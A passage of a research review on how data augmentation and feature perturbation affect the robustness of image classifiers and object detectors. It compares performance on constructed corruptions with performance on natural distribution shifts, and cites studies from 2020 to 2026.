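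Raw accuracy on a shifted test set can mislead, because a better classifier usually does better everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the models without any robustness method. It predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted images from its accuracy on the standard ones. They define effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the shifted images − β(accuracy on the standard images)

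Suppose ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the shifted images. A model with 80% standard accuracy that scores 71% on the shifted images then has an effective robustness of 3 points. A model with 85% standard accuracy that scores 73% on them has no effective robustness if ordinary models with 85% standard accuracy also score 73%.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much more data helped most, but even in the best case it only cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. A few corruptions, such as brightness and blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average did. Yet models trained with those corruptions had no substantial effective robustness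 on the new datasets, so a corruption that predicts natural robustness isn't necessarily useful as a training augmentation.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, using different natural shifts. Their ImageNet-R test set has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A standard network misclassified 63.9% of them. AugMix, which randomly combines simple image operations, lowered the error to 58.9%, and adding the paper's new method, DeepAugment, lowered it to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed (from 7.9% to 8.0%), so the gain didn't come from a better classifier overall.

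DeepAugment is closely related to feature noise. It passes each training image through a network that outputs another image, such as a compression network, and randomly distorts that network's weights and activations, for example by setting some to zero or reversing their signs. The classifier then trains on the distorted images. DeepAugment does not search for distortions that raise the classifier's loss. Simple random pixel noise lowered the ImageNet-R error only to 62.1%, so the variety of the distortions seems to have mattered.

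Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, also helped on these real photographs.

The two sets of results are compatible. Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R, and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for DeepAugment with AugMix. The disagreement is mostly about which natural shifts to count. ImageNetV2 contains the same sort of photographs as ImageNet, so there is no change of style for an augmentation to prepare a model for. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that correcting for statistical biases in ImageNetV2 shrinks the usual drop in accuracy from 11–14% to 3.6%, which, if correct, leaves little for any method to fix.

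### Similarity between the augmentation and the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that an augmentation mostly helps with corruptions that produce similar-looking images. In a small experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph. The overlaid copies look blurred, so these networks did better on motion blur even though blur was not one of the training operations. Training with colour changes did not improve performance on motion blur.

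To measure similarity, they recorded how each operation changes the features in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over many images. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where f(a) is the average feature change for one sampled augmentation a, and f̄(c) is the average change for the corruption c. They used the nearest of 100,000 samples because a network seems to need only a few similar examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

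They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine image operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

So methods may score well on ImageNet-C because their augmentations happen to resemble its corruptions. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built ten new corruptions that were unlike the old ones but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows the error in percent.

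| Training augmentation | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain over default on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarially learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On the new corruptions, AugMix kept 60% of its gain, and the other three methods kept about half or less. The learned noise kept about 40%. Because it alters pixels instead of features, this result is only indirect evidence about Qiao and Peng's method, but it strengthens the suspicion that training on noise gives a method an advantage on benchmarks full of noise. Five robust models that didn't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error on them, which suggests that the new corruptions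 weren't simply harder.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain the conflict between the two 2020 studies, though they ran no tests on natural shifts. The idea fits the results on real blur and ImageNetV2. It is less useful for planning, because measuring the distance to a target requires images from that target.

### Newer evidence from 2025 and 2026

Scores on constructed shifts have kept rising. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, ten points above the best 2021 result for learned feature noise. They trained on generated images whose style had been changed, which made the images less realistic by a standard measure but more useful for training. Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes instead of ten, was 74.9%, so only CIFAR-10-C is close to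 its ceiling.

The strongest recent case for constructed tests comes from street scenes. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and compared their scores on 15 corruptions with their scores on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the average scores was 0.76. Individual conditions varied a lot:

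| Constructed test | Natural test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated snow | Real snow | 0.87 |
| Simulated frost | Real fog | 0.68 |
| Simulated fog | Real fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Real night | 0.27 |

Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name does not reliably indicate which real shift it best approximates.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average. This seems too strong, because they correlated raw scores. A better segmentation network will tend to score higher on clear streets, simulated snow and real snow, which could produce a high correlation even if no robustness method's gains carried over. Effective robustness addresses this problem. Their low correlations for fog and night are harder to dismiss, since differences in general quality should have raised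 those too.

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) found that training methods for vision transformers ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, a fine-tuned model scored 75.5%, one trained from scratch scored 72.2%, and three trained to imitate another network scored about 71%. This ranking is uncertain because the fine-tuned and from-scratch results each come from a single run. Completing the training schedule also raised one imitating model's score from 64.5% to 70.7%, more than the gap between the methods.

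*CNS-Bench* (2025) reports a more positive result. Fine-tuning a network on an equal mixture of ImageNet photographs and synthetic images improved its accuracy on a shifted real-world dataset, without a significant decline on ImageNet. The paper also shows that model rankings on ImageNet-C can change with corruption severity, which an overall average hides. It notes that the renditions in ImageNet-R often differ from photographs in shape and perspective, so style alone may not explain the errors on that dataset.

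Constructed tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. A designer can thicken the fog while keeping the street, traffic and camera the same, and see exactly when a detector fails. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work in which simulated environments reproduced many of the trends seen in real tests of object detectors, but they caution that such conclusions depend on how well the simulation represents real conditions.

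### Feature perturbation in object detection

In *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026) compared nine ways of perturbing features in the same small object detector. They applied each at the same three layers, with the same probability, and switched it off for testing. The comparison includes DSU, normalization perturbation (NP) and two methods that learn their perturbations, CCFP and UniFreqSDG, but not Qiao and Peng's noise.

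Their own method, DISP, uses random noise. A Fourier transform describes each feature map as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). DISP leaves the amplitudes alone and changes the phases:

φ′ = φ + ρδ

Here δ is random noise, partly shared between the feature channels, and ρ sets its strength. In the main experiments, DISP changes only medium-frequency waves. AmpMix does the reverse, mixing amplitudes and keeping the phases.

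One group of detectors trained on 5,011 photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard detection dataset, and was tested on clip art, watercolours and COCO photographs, all natural shifts. The other group trained on about 1,120 drone photographs of power-line insulators in clear weather and had to find damaged insulators in rain, fog and snow. This shift is constructed, because the weather is simulated, according to the paper's appendix. The table shows mean average precision for six of the nine methods, counting a detection as correct if it overlaps the true box enough.

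| Perturbation | Clip art | Watercolours | COCO photographs | Mean of the three | Mean in simulated weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 47.1 |
| NP | 5.1 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 44.7 |
| DSU | 4.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| CCFP (learned) | 4.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 42.3 |
| UniFreqSDG (learned) | 6.1 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 8.2 | 45.8 |
| AmpMix | 6.1 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 8.5 | 48.4 |
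| DISP | 6.7 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 48.7 |

All nine methods helped on clip art and watercolours, though the detectors still performed very poorly on both. On COCO photographs, the best method gained 0.6 points and two methods did worse than no perturbation. About 70% of DISP's average gain came from watercolours.

In simulated weather, seven of the nine methods scored below the unperturbed detector. So these perturbations mostly helped on a natural change of style and mostly hurt on a constructed change of weather. If constructed shifts were simply easier to prepare for, we would expect the opposite. One possible reason is that seven of the perturbations also lowered the detector's score in clear weather, by 1.4 to 8.3 points, and a detector trained on so few images may have little accuracy to spare.

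The scores have no error bars, so DISP's lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points over AmpMix is weak evidence that it is better. Benelmostafa and Baroud don't treat the lead as a large improvement. They also adapted every method to the same layers, so a method might do better in its original form.

Their main aim was to describe what perturbations do to the features, using four measures:

- *Feature displacement* is the size of the change divided by the size of the original features. A value of 0.2 means the change is one fifth as large as the features.
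- *Relational displacement* is the relative change in how strongly pairs of feature channels respond together. It is zero if all these relationships stay the same.
- *Task-region ratio* compares the relative change in the background with the relative change inside the objects. A value of 1.14 means the background changes 14% more.
- *Subspace deviation* is the share of the change that lies outside the main directions of the clean features.

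Several of the better methods fell within a limited region of these four measures, with moderate changes to the features. Benelmostafa and Baroud present this as a hypothesis because they used only two benchmarks and one detector, and identified the region using target scores.

Their own measurements are another reason for caution, because they use only source images and so capture how far the features move but not whether they move towards the target. On the insulator photographs, AmpMix and CCFP have almost the same feature displacement (0.338 and 0.344), relational displacement (0.488 and 0.503), task-region ratio (1.33 and 1.30) and subspace deviation (0.40 and 0.42), yet their scores in simulated weather differ by six points. Two perturbations could have the same four values even if one made the features more like those of watercolours and the other made them less so.

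In the tests of DISP, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the feature displacement from 0.16 to 0.53 but lowered the mean score on the three unseen targets from 9.0 to 6.1. This counts against M-ADA's idea that synthetic domains should lie as far from the source as their labels allow, though the result covers only one kind of noise.

### Drawings and wildlife photographs

DomainNet has a wider range of natural shifts. *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* compares ten methods trained on its photographs and tested on the other five domains. Four of them show the pattern (accuracy in percent).

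| Target | Adversarial images (2018) | RandAugment | AdvST | BiSDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 40.2 | 41.1 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| Paintings | 38.2 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 43.1 |
| Sketches | 24.8 | 30.4 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| Infographics | 13.8 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Quick drawings | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 24.3 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 28.3 |

The target domain affects scores far more than the choice of method does. BiSDG scores 36 points higher on paintings than on quick drawings, while the averages of all ten methods lie within 4.3 points of each other. A painting usually keeps an object's colours, parts and proportions. A quick drawing may be only a few crooked lines, so it changes the geometry and loses most of the detail as well as changing the style.

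BiSDG beat RandAugment by 16 points on the digits but by only two on DomainNet. DomainNet has far more classes and is harder, which may compress the differences. Still, a large gain on the digits evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain on more varied images.

Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife camera photographs, is closer to a practical application. Cho and Chunara trained on photographs from one location and tested on three others. Average accuracy rose from 20.6% with ERM to 26.1% with RandAugment and weight averaging. Almost 90% of this gain came from one location, where accuracy rose from 22.9% to 37.5%. At another it rose from 22.9% to 25.6%, and at the third it fell from 15.9% to 15.3%. The paper names location 38 as the source but also lists it as a target, so it's unclear which location the models trained on.

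Results on the VLCS photographs are also mixed. Plain RandAugment scored below ERM on all three targets. With weight averaging, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 65.8% on one target collection but fell from 74.3% to 70.7% on another. Random image operations only partly reproduce the differences between these collections.

### Which kinds of shift benefit

Most natural test sets change several things at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets that separate these changes. For the first, they trained classifiers on 200,000 Street View photographs of storefronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, all taken in 2019 with a new camera, and tested them on photographs that differed only in country, year or camera. The second varies the size, visibility or viewpoint of clothing in photographs.

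The table sorts results from these tests and the detection study by the main kind of change. It shows AugMix for all the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues and DISP for detection, so that the method is not chosen row by row for the best result. Scores are accuracy for renditions and storefronts and mean average precision for the rest, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Main kind of change | Natural test | No augmentation | With augmentation |
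|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | photographs to renditions | 36.1 | 41.1 |
| Appearance | photographs to watercolours | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Geometry | clothing that appears smaller | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| Content | clothing that is mostly hidden | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Content | storefronts in France | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Content | VOC to COCO photographs | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| Sensor | older Street View camera | 71.4 | 72.0 |

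Among the storefront tests, accuracy dropped by far the most in France. The ordinary classifier's error more than doubled, from 27.2% on North American storefronts to 56.7% on French ones. French buildings and shop designs look different, and altering photographs of American storefronts doesn't reproduce those differences. Style transfer and DeepAugment, which both helped on ImageNet-R, raised the error in France to 59.3% and 59.1%. AugMix lowered it slightly, but about half of that gain also appeared on North American storefronts, so it was partly a general improvement.

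Geometry is difficult for a similar reason, since rotating or stretching a flat picture doesn't reveal the back of a coat. The one clear exception in the clothing tests was clothes photographed without a wearer, where AugMix raised the score from 50.5 to 57.3. But pretraining on about 14 million labelled images scored 63.0, perhaps because those images already included many unworn clothes.

Augmentation helps with some sensor shifts more than others. The older Street View camera raised the ordinary classifier's error by only 1.4 points, so augmentation had little accuracy to recover. A change of medical scanner mainly changes how images look, and random augmentation brought large gains there. How large a shift is and whether augmentation can imitate it seem to matter more than whether a sensor caused it.

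Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, where the network combines local cues into objects. Most feature perturbations act on early layers, which mainly capture appearance. This may be another reason why these perturbations help with watercolours but hardly at all with new photographs, though no experiment here tests this directly.

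### Choosing settings without the targets

Published gains can also fail to carry over because researchers chose the settings using target data. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 50%, and chance differences between training runs change each measured score by about one point. The best of the 20 will typically score about 51.9%, which looks like a gain of almost two points where none exists. Settings can also differ in which targets they suit, in which case researchers may choose one that suits the targets they tested but does worse on others.

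Benelmostafa and Baroud tried eight settings of DISP on the photographs and report the best, which had a mean score of 9.0 on the unseen targets. The worst scored 6.1. The second best scored 8.3, which is below AmpMix's score, although that score is also the best of four settings. In both cases, the reported setting also had the highest score on source images, so a researcher without target data could have made the same choice.

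BiSDG's main settings match the values that scored best on SYN, one of its test domains. Accuracy changed little across most of the range, so any tuning on SYN probably didn't inflate the results much. The share of weights that Cho and Chunara average matters more. Depending on that share, their method improved on plain RandAugment by 1.1 to 3.3 points on the wildlife photographs.

The usual alternative to validating on the test distribution is to choose settings by accuracy on held-out source images. But these images contain no shift, so they tend to favour settings that fit the source closely. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) calls validation on the test distribution "a malpractice to avoid". It proposes applying a broad list of augmentations to source images and choosing the model that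 does best on the altered images.

This test is too easy if a model has already trained on the same augmentations. Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore divide the types of augmentation into groups, train with some groups and validate on the others, then repeat with different groups held out. For example, a model might train on colour changes and blur, then be validated on rotations. Compared with ordinary source validation, their procedure improved accuracy by 15.4% in relative terms when choosing between methods, and by 1.6% when choosing a learning rate. A relative gain of 15.4% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 57.7%.

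They also report a high correlation between validation and test accuracy for several methods and datasets. This is evidence that constructed shifts can contain useful information about unseen targets if they are varied enough. But the validation set misses the same shifts that augmentation misses. If none of its alterations resemble the move to France, it can't show which model will recognize French storefronts.

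In a related recommendation, Mintun and colleagues say corruption benchmarks need separate corruptions for validation and testing. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and many augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations, so these are tiny datasets if each type counts as one example. The validation corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C look too similar to the test ones to provide a separate check.

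### A test that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare gains instead of raw scores. Researchers would train the same network on one source with ERM, random augmentation and learned feature noise, several times each. They would use altered source images to choose all settings, and fix those settings before looking at any natural target.

They would then test every model on matched pairs of constructed and natural shifts, such as simulated and real fog on similar streets, or digitally altered contrast and scans from another machine. The classes and labelling rules would stay the same, and only one factor would change at a time, as in the storefront data. The experiment should also include shifts that no simple image operation reproduces, such as testing on images from another country.

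Researchers would subtract the ERM score from each method's score on both the constructed and the natural shift in a pair, then adjust for any change in source accuracy. If learned noise gains 10 points in simulated fog, a gain of 8 in real fog would mean that most of the benefit carried over, while a gain of 1 would mean that very little did. They should report these differences separately for each kind of shift, because a failure on new content could be hard to see if it were combined with a strong result on blur.

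The number of targets would matter more than the number of images. A thousand images from one new hospital give a precise estimate of a model's accuracy there, but they are only one example of a change of hospital. Testing at 20 or 30 hospitals would show how often the gain carries over and how much it varies.
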